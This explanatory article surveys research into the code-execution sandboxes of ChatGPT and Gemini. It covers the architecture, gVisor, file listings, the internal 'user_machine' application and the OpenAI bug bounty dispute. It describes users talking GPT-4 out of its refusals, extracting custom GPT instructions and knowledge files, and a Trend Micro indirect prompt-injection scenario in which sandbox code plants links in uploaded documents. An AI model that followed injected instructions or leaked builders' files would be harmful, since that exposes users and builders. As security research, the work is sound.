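# What security researchers found inside the code execution sandboxes of ChatGPT and Gemini

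## What are these sandboxes, and how can a user look inside one?

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are chatbots that can write small programs and run them on their makers' servers while answering a question. The programs run in a sandbox, a closed environment where untrusted code can run without reaching the company's other systems or other users. From 2023 to 2025, security researchers and curious users had the chatbots list the files inside their sandboxes, copied some of those files out, and published what they saw. Some also reported their findings as security flaws, but the companies did not always agree that there was anything to fix.

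### Why a chatbot runs code

A language model, the kind of program behind both chatbots, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. This works well for prose but much less well for arithmetic. *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023) gives examples of harder tasks for Google's chatbot, then named Bard, such as finding the prime factors of 15683615 or spelling "Lollipop" backwards. A model that answers directly has to guess the digits or letters, while a few lines of correct code get them right every time. On Google's internal test problems, running code made Bard's answers to computational questions about 30% more accurate.

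OpenAI gave a more basic reason in *ChatGPT plugins*. A language model can only emit text, so another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. OpenAI supplied an interpreter for the programming language Python to do this, and suggested using it for mathematics, data analysis and converting files between formats.

According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI announced this feature, Code Interpreter, on 23 March 2023, at first for people on a waitlist. It began rolling the feature out to all subscribers of the paid Plus plan on 6 July. By 28 August OpenAI had renamed the feature Advanced Data Analysis, though the company still uses the old name in its developer documentation.

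On 7 June 2023, Google's chatbot Bard began to run code in the background, without the user asking, whenever a calculation seemed likely to help answer a question. Google added charts on 16 November, according to its changelog, which appears in TestingCatalog's *Google Bard rolls out math equation assistance and data visualization features*. Google renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*), so earlier investigations of its sandbox use the name Bard and later ones use Gemini.

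### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales to ChatGPT and asks for the monthly average. The request then takes roughly this course:

1. ChatGPT's backend servers receive the question and pass it to the model.
2. The model writes a short Python program that opens the spreadsheet and computes the average.
3. If the conversation has no sandbox yet, the service starts one. It takes the form of a container, a packaged set of files and processes that runs apart from others on the same machine.
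4. The backend sends the program to a small web server inside the container, which hands it to Jupyter, a tool that runs Python piece by piece and keeps the results in memory.
5. The output travels back the same way, and the model uses it to write the reply.

Most of this detail comes from *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's study for the security company Trend Micro. Park worked out the architecture from inside the sandbox by looking at which processes were running and what the sandbox's web server could do. OpenAI's help page, *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, gives less detail but also describes a Jupyter environment.

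In 2023 OpenAI described a sandbox session that lasts for the length of a conversation, up to a time limit, so that a second program can build on the results of the first. In the version for developers, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a container expires after 20 minutes without use and its data is lost. Code in ChatGPT's sandbox has no internet access. OpenAI blocked it at launch, accepting that this made the tool less useful, and the 2026 help page still rules out external web requests.

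### Containers, kernels and gVisor

From the inside a container looks like a whole computer, with its own folders and its own list of running programs. Underneath, it usually shares something important with its neighbours, namely the kernel. This is the core of an operating system, which programs must ask for files, memory and network access. Ordinary containers on one machine all send these requests to the same kernel. A flaw in that kernel can therefore give a malicious program control of the whole machine, which is why gVisor's developers describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". (A system call is one request to the kernel, and the host is the real machine.)

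gVisor is Google's open-source program for closing off that route, and investigators have found signs of it in both companies' sandboxes. It answers a sandboxed program's kernel requests itself, so that few reach the real kernel.

When the Python program opens the sales spreadsheet on an ordinary computer, it sends a request to the kernel, which checks that the program may read the file and returns a handle for reading it. Under gVisor, a component named the Sentry intercepts that request. The Sentry looks for the spreadsheet in the container's own folders, which a companion process called the Gofer has already given it access to. If it finds the file, it makes its own request to the real kernel and gives the program a handle. The program's original request never reaches the real kernel. The program can't open files elsewhere on the host, because the Sentry can work only in the container's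 folders.

gVisor's *Filesystem* guide describes this as the default. In a stricter and slower setting, the Gofer opens the files for the Sentry. Some requests never reach the host. For example, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in a table it keeps for the sandbox, and the host has no process matching that entry. A user looking inside such a sandbox therefore sees partly real files and partly gVisor's imitation of a computer.

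A security boundary is a line that the vendor promises code or data cannot cross. The wall around the sandbox is one, and a sandbox escape means breaking through it to run code or read data outside. gVisor's developers say an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, to escape. They also say that an attacker inside the sandbox still has access to whatever the operator has put there.

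### Why listing files needs no break-in

The sandbox is meant to run Python, so a user can list the contents of a folder in it with a one-line command. The user doesn't have to know the command, since the model will often write it when asked in plain English.

One of the developers of Code Interpreter wrote in 2023, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, that neither the model nor the Python interpreter was meant as a security boundary, and that the sandbox gave no access to anything private or sensitive, including the code that operated the service. The developer compared the sandbox to a machine rented from Amazon's cloud service, where nobody would be surprised to find system files. The rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities within its published scope, similarly class running code inside the sandbox as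 an intended feature, as quoted by Willison in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty*.

The model often refused to list or read files outside the uploads folder, and "jailbreaking" in the post's title refers to the ways its author found to change that answer. A refusal may stop a user who takes it at face value, but it is only text and does not change the permissions on the files. According to the developer, some of these limits were there to keep the model from damaging its own working environment, and OpenAI did not want many of the refusals.

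### Telling real output from invention

The harder problem is knowing whether a file listing is real. Language models hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Their training data, drawn from a large part of the internet, includes many listings of Linux folders, so they can write a convincing one without running anything. One reader of the LessWrong post asked how its author knew that the commands had run at all. The author conceded that at least a third of the constraints GPT-4 had described were probably hallucinated.

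A model can also understate what its sandbox can do. GPT-4 wrote to the same author that the sandbox ignored Python's command for pausing a program, but the command paused the program for the right length of time. Willison, in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*, likewise found that the chatbot often replied that it couldn't run programs he had uploaded, then ran them when he persisted. A model's description of its own sandbox is poor evidence of what the sandbox can or can't do, so an investigator needs other evidence.

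A user can start by looking at the code that ran. ChatGPT shows it under an option labelled "View Analysis", according to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide, and Bard had a similar link below its charts. For developers, Google's *Code execution* documentation shows the code and its result as separate steps, apart from the model's prose. That separation matters because a model can run a real command and still misreport the result.

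Bard made this check difficult. Krawczyk and Subramanya had warned at the launch that it might leave the executed code out of its answer. In *Exploring Google Bard's Data Visualization Feature (Code Interpreter)*, published on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Bard often altered the code he supplied, and he advised readers to check what had really run. The listings in his appendix vary in quality. In one, 16 system library files carry the same version number, 2.27, as files from a single release would. Another purports to show the folder where Linux keeps information about running processes, but it repeats the same few names over and over at the same level and ends in a string of 2s. This cannot be a faithful listing, because a folder cannot hold two entries with the same name.

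Repeating a request also helps a user judge whether the output is real, ideally in a fresh conversation from another account. Several readers of the LessWrong post described similar finds, and one had obtained what looked like the code of the sandbox's web server after asking for the files in the home directory. Matching results are weak evidence if the names are ordinary, since the same model may make the same guess twice, but they are stronger if strangers get the same odd name. A different result doesn't prove that the first was invented, because the vendors change their sandboxes. Rehberger saw a program in Bard's sandbox in November 2023 that was gone when he came back, apparently replaced by one with a different name.

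The best evidence is a file whose contents someone can verify. In April 2023 Willison uploaded Deno, a program for running JavaScript, and had the sandbox run it and print its version. The output was 1.33.1, along with the exact versions of two of Deno's components. The uploaded file's name contained no version number, and ChatGPT's training data at the time ended in September 2021, well before that release, so it is very unlikely that the model guessed all three numbers.

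Code in the sandbox had identified the system as a particular release of Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Willison then prepared a copy of the programming language Lua for that release on his own laptop and uploaded it to the sandbox, where it ran. This suggests that the description of the system was not invented, though it does not prove every detail, since a program can work on more than one release.

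An accurate copy of a public file does not show that it came from the sandbox, because the file may have been in the model's training data. Jack Ivers ran into this problem in 2023, in a report he later retracted.

In *Did GPT-4 Code Interpreter Escape From Its Sandbox?*, Ivers described uploading four PDF templates for business proposals and asking the chatbot to combine them into one document. About a third of the way into a long conversation, it began to treat the files as different documents. It briefly treated one as a German text, then settled on treating all four as documents about AI research. Ivers found the originals of two of them on research sites, so the chatbot had not made up the text. He considered three explanations: another user's sandbox, material embedded in the model, or sample data installed with a Python library. He leaned towards a mix-up of file names in storage shared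 by several users, which would mean that files were leaking between accounts. He suspected this because, in one or two cases, the unfamiliar document's author had a name similar to one on his own file.

Simon Willison persuaded Ivers to drop his claim of an escape. Another explanation fitted the similar names at least as well. The model may have relied on the name of an uploaded file, connected it with a document from its training data, and presented that document's text as the file's contents. Ivers added a note at the top of his report withdrawing the claim.

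Ivers's web search showed that two of the documents existed, which would be expected whether the chatbot had leaked them or repeated its training data. It couldn't show where the chatbot had got them. The retraction rests on a conversation and on the better fit of Willison's explanation, and two of the four documents remain untraced. Ivers had the original PDFs, so he could have checked whether his proposals were still in the sandbox by running a line of Python to print the size and opening words of each file there.

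## What did the early explorers find in ChatGPT's sandbox?

Nikola Jurkovich, who wrote the LessWrong post *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, tested the sandbox more methodically than Ivers. Jurkovich asked GPT-4 which rules it had to follow there, then had it try to break them. The testing took about 20 hours in early and mid-May 2023, when, according to the newsletter Latent Space, only alpha testers had Code Interpreter. Jurkovich told OpenAI about the results that month and published them in the summer, when most of them still held. The post opens with a disclaimer that Jurkovich knew little about security and had learned much of it from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

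### Six rules and how they failed

GPT-4 listed much the same rules each time Jurkovich asked. It had to keep each conversation separate, run no system commands and stay within limits on computing resources. It could read, write and delete files only in the upload folder, /mnt/data, which Jurkovich counted as three rules.

The three file rules were the first to fail. GPT-4 could read almost any file in the sandbox, including Linux system files, and could write and delete files outside the uploads folder. But Jurkovich later commented that one important file, which handled web requests, was read-only.

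Jurkovich saved a small text file in one conversation and opened it in another, so the rule about separate conversations did not always hold. However, Jurkovich never noticed two different users on the same machine.

System commands are small programs that come with the operating system, such as the one that lists a folder's contents. GPT-4 sometimes ran that command and sometimes refused. OpenAI had removed another command, "ping", which tests the connection to a distant computer, from the sandbox. Jurkovich found that a Python library already installed there could do the same job, and GPT-4 ran it without refusing. But the test messages never reached the internet, because OpenAI blocked the sandbox's network traffic.

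The resource limits were partly real. The sandbox stopped each Python process after 120 seconds and let it write only about 12 GB to disk. But GPT-4 could run several processes in a row within a single reply, each within the limits. Jurkovich used this to write more than 80 GB of files within minutes, at an average of about 0.3 GB a second. Two sessions crashed at around 90 GB, so there was some ceiling, but it didn't match the disk size GPT-4 reported.

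Jurkovich never saw the instructions that OpenAI had given GPT-4, and suspected that the model had invented some of the constraints it described. A broken rule may therefore be one that OpenAI never set. The time limit and the network block are more certain, because Jurkovich ran into both.

### The hardware, the internal folder and the README

Jurkovich thought the sandbox also revealed details about OpenAI's equipment. The speed of writing data hinted at the type of storage, and the way OpenAI assigned network addresses suggested roughly how many sandbox machines it could run at once.

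A reader added that one machine had an Intel Xeon processor with 16 cores, 54.93 GB of memory, and a Linux kernel dated January 2016. Others were surprised that OpenAI would give each user so much. One doubted that it did, because a host can assign the same memory to several sandboxes, which works as long as they don't all use it at once. The kernel date has some independent support from OpenAI's bug bounty rules, which, as Willison (2024) quotes them, give the same date as a sign that code is still running inside the sandbox.

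Jurkovich's most suggestive find was a hidden folder with "internal" in its name. Users could download the program it held, which received requests from ChatGPT's servers. Jurkovich considered this a weakness because attackers who can read a program can search it for mistakes. Another reader had already sent the tool's code to OpenAI's bug bounty program and been told that this was not a bug.

OpenAI had also left a README, a file programmers use to introduce their software. In it, the company thanked people for using Code Interpreter, explained that each user got a separate sandboxed system, and added that "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system."

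So OpenAI had foreseen at least the browsing. Jurkovich argued that the other findings still mattered: users could easily get around the model's rules and the rate limits, run commands that OpenAI had disabled, and infer things about its hardware. The post concludes that OpenAI's security was too weak, at least in this low-stakes setting, to stop a moderately determined tester, and that developers struggle to make even fairly weak models follow rules reliably.

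### Paul McMillan's answer

Both conclusions depend on the assumption that OpenAI wanted to prevent what Jurkovich did. Paul McMillan, who had helped build the feature, replied under the post that OpenAI mostly didn't. He was the commenter who placed the security boundary outside both the model and the Python interpreter. He didn't consider even the code that operated the service private, so by his account the contents of the internal folder weren't secret.

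McMillan explained that some of the limits were there to guide the model, such as the idea that it could read and write only in certain places. Others mainly kept users from jamming their own sandbox by accident, though he conceded that a determined user could still do it. The block on internet access protected other people. He said OpenAI had been generous with memory and disk space because the feature was still in development. It also had external controls that users couldn't see, and it stepped in when it noticed excessive abuse or an effect on other users. He expected the limits to change as the service matured.

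This fits what Jurkovich saw. The restrictions that failed were ones McMillan described as guidance or as protection against accidents, while the network block, which he described as protection for others, held. The same point was in the README before anyone had complained. However, nobody could check his statement about hidden controls from inside the sandbox, and readers had only his word that the code was harmless to publish.

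If, as McMillan's reply suggests, OpenAI never meant to keep users out of these folders, reaching them reveals little about its security. But GPT-4 still treated the restrictions as binding, then dropped them under mild pressure, which would matter more in a setting where the rules were serious.

### The argument among the readers

Commenters on the post argued about whether OpenAI had thought well or badly about security. One reader considered its approach sensible because people who can run any Python program will end up in control of the machine it runs on, so a company should assume they will and put its defences outside the machine. The same reader thought that telling the model about limits that don't exist was an easy way to discourage waste, and that it did no great harm if this sometimes failed. Another reader saw nothing in the post that a customer couldn't do on any rented cloud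 machine.

A more critical reader rated OpenAI's security "not terrible" but no better than that of an average software company, and such companies get hacked all the time. The reader thought OpenAI lacked a "security mindset", roughly the habit of looking at every part of a system as an attacker would. Someone replied that OpenAI showed exactly that habit by expecting users to take over the interpreter.

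The critic conceded that the earlier judgement was premature, then made a better argument. If OpenAI leaves the inner layer loose on purpose, security depends entirely on the outer one, which must then be extremely good. People who need strong security rarely pass up a chance to add protection. To the critic, it looked as if OpenAI had taken a calculated risk for research and commercial reasons, which seemed inconsistent with the company's public warnings about how dangerous AI could become.

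Neither side had much evidence about the outer layer. Jurkovich had worked inside it, and attempts to reach the internet from there had failed. The critic was right that another layer inside would have taken an attacker some effort to get through, but it would also have hindered ordinary users, who used the tool to run programs and work with files.

### James Stanley maps the system

About a year later, the blogger James Stanley explored the same feature, apparently unaware of Jurkovich's work at first. He needed several sittings because he kept reaching the usage limit on GPT-4o. After the first sitting, he searched the web for the wording of the README, which was still in the sandbox, and found the LessWrong post. He published *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024) on 16 June.

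Stanley asked for most things in plain English. ChatGPT occasionally refused, seemingly at random, but once it had run one command in a conversation, it would run anything else he asked for. He found that describing what he wanted sometimes worked better than specifying how to do it. For example, when the usual tools for showing network addresses were missing, he asked ChatGPT to find its own address, and it wrote a Python program that did.

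The sandbox ran Debian 12, a version of Linux, with two processors and 1 GB of memory. Its settings for looking up internet addresses pointed to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Other settings suggested that it used Kubernetes, a program for starting and managing large numbers of containers. The system reported 8 exabytes (8 billion gigabytes) of disk space, which Stanley took to be an artefact of a virtual disk that grows on demand.

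One gigabyte is far less than the 55 that Jurkovich's reader had seen, but Stanley's own listing supports the lower figure. It gives each running process's memory use in kilobytes and as a percentage of the total. Dividing the first number by the second gives a total of almost exactly 1 GB for the web server and for each of the three Python sessions. A model making up the listing would be unlikely to produce four pairs of numbers that all agree on the total.

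Only a few processes were running. A small program called tini starts the others and shuts down the container when the main one ends. The main process was a web server, uvicorn, running an application named "user_machine". Three sessions of IPython, the part of Jupyter that executes Python code, were also running. Stanley could see a need for only one, and speculated that the others might be for background jobs, such as choosing a title for the conversation.

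A web server seemed odd in a sandbox with no network access. Stanley couldn't reach anything on the public internet, even by IP address. When he had ChatGPT list the open connections, he found one coming in to the web server from another machine on the internal network, but his attempt to connect back to that machine failed. The sandbox evidently accepted connections from outside, though programs running in it couldn't make their own.

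### What the internal application does

Stanley found the application's code by having ChatGPT search for its name, "user_machine". It was under /home/sandbox/.openai_internal, a hidden folder in the sandbox user's home directory. The main file was about 650 lines long. ChatGPT cut off long output, so he had it print the file in pieces of about 5,000 bytes and joined them by hand. He later discovered that he could have asked for the file as a download.

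The code was probably real. The file's name matched an entry in the list of processes, and its functions fit what the web server appeared to do. Stanley also noticed long runs of spaces where programmers usually write comments, as if someone had blanked the comments out before installing the file, and a model would be unlikely to invent that detail.

The application answers ten kinds of request. Stanley could read how it responds to each, but he had to infer when ChatGPT's servers, on the other side of the wall, send them. For a user who uploads a spreadsheet of sales and asks for a chart, his reading gives roughly this sequence:

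1. ChatGPT's servers send the spreadsheet to the application with the location where it should go. The application accepts files of up to 1 GB. Stanley wasn't certain of this step, since OpenAI could also place uploads in the sandbox through a shared disk.
2. The servers ask for a new Python session, and the application starts one. Jupyter's name for such a session is a "kernel", which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.
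3. The servers open a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both ends can send messages at any time. They pass the model's code through it to the Python session, and the output comes back the same way.
4. If the code has saved the chart as a file, the servers can check that the file exists and how large it is, then fetch it for the user to download.
5. The servers can ask how much time the Python session has left, or shut it down.

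Two more kinds of request let the servers check that the application is still running. The last one returns an identifier for the sandbox. Stanley wasn't sure of its purpose but suggested that OpenAI might use it to check that it hadn't mixed up two users' sandboxes.

Every exchange in this sequence begins outside the sandbox, so OpenAI can block outgoing traffic without breaking the feature. The application contains no part of the language model, and on Stanley's reading it only connects ChatGPT's servers to a Python session.

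### Why Stanley reported no vulnerability

Stanley looked for flaws, and the closest he came to finding one was a small inconsistency. The function that checks for a file adds a slash to the front of its path, but the function that downloads a file doesn't. He said it looked a bit like a bug "if you squint".

Stanley also considered replacing the application with his own version. He thought changing the file would be easy, but the change would take effect only after the web server restarted. When the server stops, tini closes the whole container, and the next one starts with the original file. He tried two ways around this, and the sandbox reset each time.

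Replacing the application would have gained Stanley little even if it had worked. He could already run any code he wanted in the sandbox, so a modified application could add little more than permission to upload files larger than 1 GB, and he assumed that OpenAI enforced this limit elsewhere too. The only promising use he could think of was to send malformed answers to ChatGPT's servers in the hope that the program receiving them had a flaw, but he had no evidence of one. Without such a flaw, he had no way past the firewall and could only run code inside the sandbox, which OpenAI already allowed.

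He therefore concluded that the system was "working as intended", and much better than he had expected. OpenAI could have hidden the application's code by running it under a different user account from the user's Python programs, but he didn't think the exposure mattered much. He considered the overlap between conversations that Jurkovich had reported a real bug, but when he tested for it, it appeared to be gone.

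Stanley, who had less reason than McMillan to defend OpenAI, reached nearly the same position. He had read the internal code and found it dull, which makes McMillan's remark that it wasn't sensitive easier to believe. But one person reading 650 lines is less thorough than an audit, and Stanley didn't see the code on the other end of the connection.

### Trend Micro's version of the same picture

Sean Park published the Trend Micro study on 5 May 2025. Park's full technical brief, *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, describes Debian 12, uvicorn, Jupyter and the same internal folder. Park downloaded the whole application from that folder as one archive. Stanley had not named the software behind the container or the application. Park identified it as Docker, the best-known program for making containers, and FastAPI, a toolkit for building web services in Python. Park also confirmed the use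 of Kubernetes.

Park also examined Canvas, a separate writing and coding workspace in ChatGPT that runs Python in the user's browser. Canvas has its own home folder and, unlike Code Interpreter's sandbox, can reach the internet, so findings from Canvas don't apply to Code Interpreter.

The explorers disagreed about who could change the internal application. Jurkovich found its request handler read-only in 2023. Stanley thought in 2024 that the files would be easy to modify, and his process list shows the web server running under the same account as the user's code. Park said that only root, the administrator's account, had access to the application's folder, but this restriction can't have stopped people reading the code, since Park could still copy it out through an ordinary conversation. OpenAI may have changed the permissions between these visits, or Stanley may have been too optimistic,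 since he doesn't report a successful edit. Park said an attacker could still tamper with the Python modules that the application loads, but the brief doesn't demonstrate this.

Park agreed with McMillan that the code and data in the sandbox aren't sensitive in themselves and wouldn't normally interest an attacker. An attacker would want the documents that users upload. In one experiment, Park had the sandbox run a background program that watched for new Word and Excel files and replaced the links in them. A user who later downloaded one of these files would get a copy containing the attacker's links. The program could keep doing this until the session ended, possibly for several hours.

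To use this against someone else, an attacker would need to get instructions into the victim's conversation, for instance by hiding them in a document the victim uploads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The experiment shows that the sandbox allowed the background program and that the program worked, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would follow hidden instructions to start one. The attack doesn't require a sandbox escape. McMillan's statement that the sandbox holds nothing private was about OpenAI's files, so it doesn't apply to private documents that users upload.

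Park's other finding is weaker. In June 2024, an Excel file with a link in one cell made ChatGPT show a general error message. By December, the same file produced a proper explanation of the error. Park inferred that the sandbox had passed on a response that ChatGPT's servers couldn't interpret, and that OpenAI had since fixed the fault. Stanley had wondered about this kind of weakness, in which a bad response from inside the sandbox disrupts a program outside it. But Park observed only a failed request, and the brief describes only what "could" have caused it. No data leaked and no code ran outside the sandbox.

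### The sandbox in December 2025 and afterwards

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had rebuilt much of the environment. Charles Leerink, an engineer in Finland, explored it after seeing a post about ChatGPT compressing its own home folder into a downloadable file. He described what he found in *Playing in the ChatGPT Sandbox*, a mid-December 2025 post on his personal site, Skadi Labs. The software image he examined had a build date of 10 December.

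Like Stanley, Leerink found Debian 12, Azure's address server, and uvicorn passing code to a Python session. But the user account had changed from "sandbox" to "oai", and a larger program, supervisord, now started everything in place of tini alone. OpenAI had also added programs that forwarded logs. A "terminal server" ran beside the Python tool, which suggests that ChatGPT could now run shell commands without going through Python. Leerink's processes were cut off after about 60 seconds, half the limit Jurkovich had encountered in 2023.

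Some of Leerink's interpretations go further than his evidence. He wrote that everything ran under the oai account, but in his own process list, supervisord and several other processes belong to root. He also inferred from three settings that OpenAI manages its sandboxes with a system called Nebula. Their values were "test-run", "test-user" and "test-vm", which look like placeholders and don't show that any such system was managing his sandbox. ChatGPT also blanked out the values of settings it treated as sensitive, so he couldn't tell whether they contained secrets or harmless text.

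Leerink also overestimated the sandbox's network access. He ran a trace from the sandbox to Google and concluded that programs inside could send traffic out, although nobody could connect in. The trace he printed shows only an internal gateway and never reaches Google. The following month, Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, found that ordinary web requests from code were still blocked. Package managers, however, could fetch and install software libraries through OpenAI's internal servers. That explains the settings Leerink found, which listed the addresses of internal package servers for Python and several other languages. Willison also found a separate tool that could download files from selected public addresses.

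Leerink tried to gain administrator rights and failed, though he doesn't describe his attempts. Neither he nor Stanley got out of the sandbox, but that doesn't prove escape is impossible. Speakers at AppSec Day Israel (2026) announced an attack on the container sandbox that reached other customers' data.

In 2026, the developer mkarots also explored the sandbox's files, running processes and network. mkarots installed version 0.2.1 of hookedllm, a package by the same developer. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, dates that version to 28 January 2026, so the test can't be older than that. Such a new and little-known package is unlikely to have come with the sandbox. The installation fits Willison's finding that the sandbox could now fetch libraries from outside, but doesn't prove it, since one of Jurkovich's readers had noticed in 2023 that users could upload a package and install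 it themselves.

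## What did Marco Figueroa report in 2024, and why did OpenAI reject it?

Marco Figueroa, who manages bug bounties for generative AI at Mozilla, explored ChatGPT's sandbox in the same year as James Stanley and saw much the same things. Stanley found nothing worth reporting, but Figueroa hoped for a reward of up to $20,000. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays researchers for flaws they find in AI models, published Figueroa's account on 14 November 2024.

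Most of what Figueroa described happened in his own sandbox, where OpenAI allows users to run code. He also extracted the instructions and files of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one user configures and can share with others. That part of his case is much stronger because the files belong to someone else.

### From an error message to a file listing

Figueroa (2024), in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, traces the discovery to May 2024, when he asked ChatGPT to restructure some Python code and got the error "directory not found". ChatGPT would have had no directory to look in if it were only writing about the code, so he wondered whether it was running the code on a real system.

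Figueroa thought that typing the Linux command for listing files would only get him a definition of it. He considered writing a Python program instead, then asked in English for the files in the top folder. ChatGPT listed folders that exist on any Linux computer, such as "bin", "dev" and "tmp". The system was Debian 12, as in Stanley's investigation. Figueroa also came across the hidden internal folder, which he calls "a backstage pass into the machine's inner workings". He doesn't explain what the programs in it do, though Stanley had done so in June.

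Next he uploaded a short Python script that prints "Hello, World!" and had ChatGPT run it. He then had ChatGPT move the script from the uploads folder to the sandbox user's home folder. When he listed the home folder, the script was there beside two ordinary settings files.

The news site BleepingComputer saw the report before publication and ran its own tests. Its article, *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS, “playbook” data* (2024), which Wancore reposted in full, describes an uploaded script that searched the whole sandbox for text files. The testers could not open the administrator's home folder or the file where Linux keeps users' scrambled passwords, so some permissions inside the sandbox worked. The article mentions that other people had explored the sandbox before but presents running uploaded scripts as new, although Willison had uploaded and run a complete JavaScript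 program there in April 2023.

A reader on the discussion site Hacker News asked Figueroa how he knew that ChatGPT hadn't made everything up. He replied that 0DIN sends the same request from a different account and accepts the answer as real if half of it matches. That is a loose test for a list of standard Linux folders. The listing is probably still real, because it agrees with Stanley's much more detailed one and BleepingComputer repeated the main steps.

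Even a real listing is weak evidence of a flaw, because any Python program can list a folder. Another Hacker News reader made much the same comparison to Amazon's cloud that McMillan made in 2023.

A user who moves the wrong files could break the sandbox, so BleepingComputer argued that OpenAI was unlikely to have intended so much freedom. But users can break only their own sandbox, and Stanley had found that a sandbox restarts with its original files after it stops. OpenAI had also announced this freedom in its README.

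### The file in a second account

One of Figueroa's observations did involve another account. He wrote that when a user shares a conversation, the recipient can access the file in the folder where it is stored, and included a screenshot from a second account. He said it was easy to imagine "endless ways this could go wrong", but he didn't describe one.

Figueroa had put the file in the sandbox himself and chosen to share the conversation. His post doesn't show the second account finding the file without that shared conversation, or seeing files from any other conversation.

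ChatGPT had let users share conversations through links since 2023. Recipients with an account could continue a shared conversation, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI introduces “Shared Links” feature for ChatGPT conversations* (2023). In its current help page, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that a shared conversation can include uploaded files and that anyone with a link from a personal account can view it. A recipient who continues the conversation gets a separate, private copy. The page dates from 2026, so these details may have been different when Figueroa ran his test.

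His post doesn't establish how the file reached the second account. ChatGPT may have copied it into a new sandbox, or both accounts may have been using the same sandbox. A shared sandbox would be more serious, because the recipient might be able to change files while the sender was still working with them. Figueroa could have tested this by editing the file from one account and checking whether it changed in the other, but he doesn't report doing so.

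Even if ChatGPT only made a copy, someone who shares a conversation for its answer may not realise that the spreadsheet behind it can be shared too.

### Instructions and files that belong to someone else

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs in November 2023. The builder of a custom GPT writes instructions for the model and can upload knowledge files for it to use in its answers. Anyone else who extracts these instructions or files gets the builder's material.

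Figueroa used 0DIN's own custom GPT as his example. He asked for its instructions and got them, and he also downloaded its knowledge files. He doesn't say whether he was logged in as the builder, who has more access than other users, so his demonstration alone doesn't prove that a stranger could have done the same.

The model receives the instructions as text, not from the sandbox, so it can repeat them to a user. In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) had already obtained the instructions for OpenAI's own GPT-building assistant by asking it to print them. An outsider can't easily tell whether the printed text is complete or partly invented, though 0DIN could have compared the output with the instructions it had written.

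The knowledge files do pass through the sandbox. If the builder has turned on Code Interpreter, ChatGPT puts them in /mnt/data with the user's uploads, where any code running in the sandbox can read them. For example, the salary website Levels.fyi uploaded a spreadsheet for its GPT to chart. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported, within days of the launch of custom GPTs, that users could ask for the spreadsheet and download it. The Decoder's writer also tried this, but on their own GPT.

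Palo Alto Networks' *OpenAI Custom GPTs* (2024) described the same problem in February. The security company listed the files and running processes in the sandbox, then read the knowledge files it had uploaded to a GPT. In May, *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) added that one custom GPT could read files belonging to another that the same person had open. By the time Figueroa published, it had been publicly known for a year that knowledge files were exposed.

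Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, note that Su and colleagues also tried to extract files from 1,000 custom GPTs and reported a success rate of 41.2%. They caution that studies of this kind generally count it as a success when a GPT gives a file's name or contents, although the model may have invented them. In a stricter test, they tried to download the original files from 450 randomly chosen custom GPTs that had knowledge files:

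| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that gave up original files | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 | 95.95% |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0% |

The researchers had collected the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs. Of these, 83,208 had both knowledge files and Code Interpreter, and the team estimated that about 80,000 would leak their files. The team also reviewed 566 of the PDFs it had downloaded. At least 163 of them, including books from major publishers and internal forms from a listed company, carried explicit copyright notices.

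OpenAI had tried to prevent these downloads. Download links for knowledge files worked for builders, but other users who clicked one got a "File not found" error. Shen and colleagues got around this block with a single request in plain English. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them.

The team could not get any files from twelve of the GPTs that had Code Interpreter enabled. In six of them the download function was broken, and in the other six the builder had instructed the GPT not to reveal its files. The team tested three such instructions on its own GPTs. One prevented every download when it was the GPT's only instruction, but prevented none when the GPT was also assigned a role. Another, which explicitly forbade downloading and copying, worked in most cases.

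Turning off Code Interpreter was more reliable, but it protected only the original files. Their text could still leak without involving the sandbox, because ChatGPT has a separate tool that searches knowledge files for relevant text. In the GPTs the team tested, this tool sent the full contents of 55.3% of the files to the user's browser. The contents didn't appear in the conversation, but someone monitoring the connection could read them.

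### Why there was no reward

When Figueroa thought he had enough for a report, he went to Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty, and saw a possible payout of $20,000. He then found that OpenAI excluded Python code run inside the sandbox unless a researcher could show that the code had escaped.

BleepingComputer also reports that Figueroa told OpenAI about five flaws, and that the company showed interest in only one and gave no plans to restrict access further. The article doesn't identify that flaw. It may have been the exposure of knowledge files, which the exclusion covers less clearly. OpenAI permits running code in the sandbox, but the complaint here is that the code can read a builder's files.

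OpenAI's public comments also varied. A spokesperson told BleepingComputer that the company was looking into the issues. A representative told Dark Reading, another security news site, that OpenAI didn't consider any of this a vulnerability or unexpected behaviour, and that Figueroa's research contained "technical inaccuracies". Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files* says the site asked for details, but reports none.

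OpenAI may have meant Figueroa's description of knowledge files, though it could have meant something else. These files are documents that the model can consult, such as a manual or a price list, and downloading them doesn't reveal how the model works. Figueroa's post, however, says that this data defines how a GPT is "taught" to think, and Dark Reading gives a similar explanation. This mistake makes the finding sound more exotic than it is, but the finding is still real because a builder may want to keep a price list private.

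### A feature or a design flaw?

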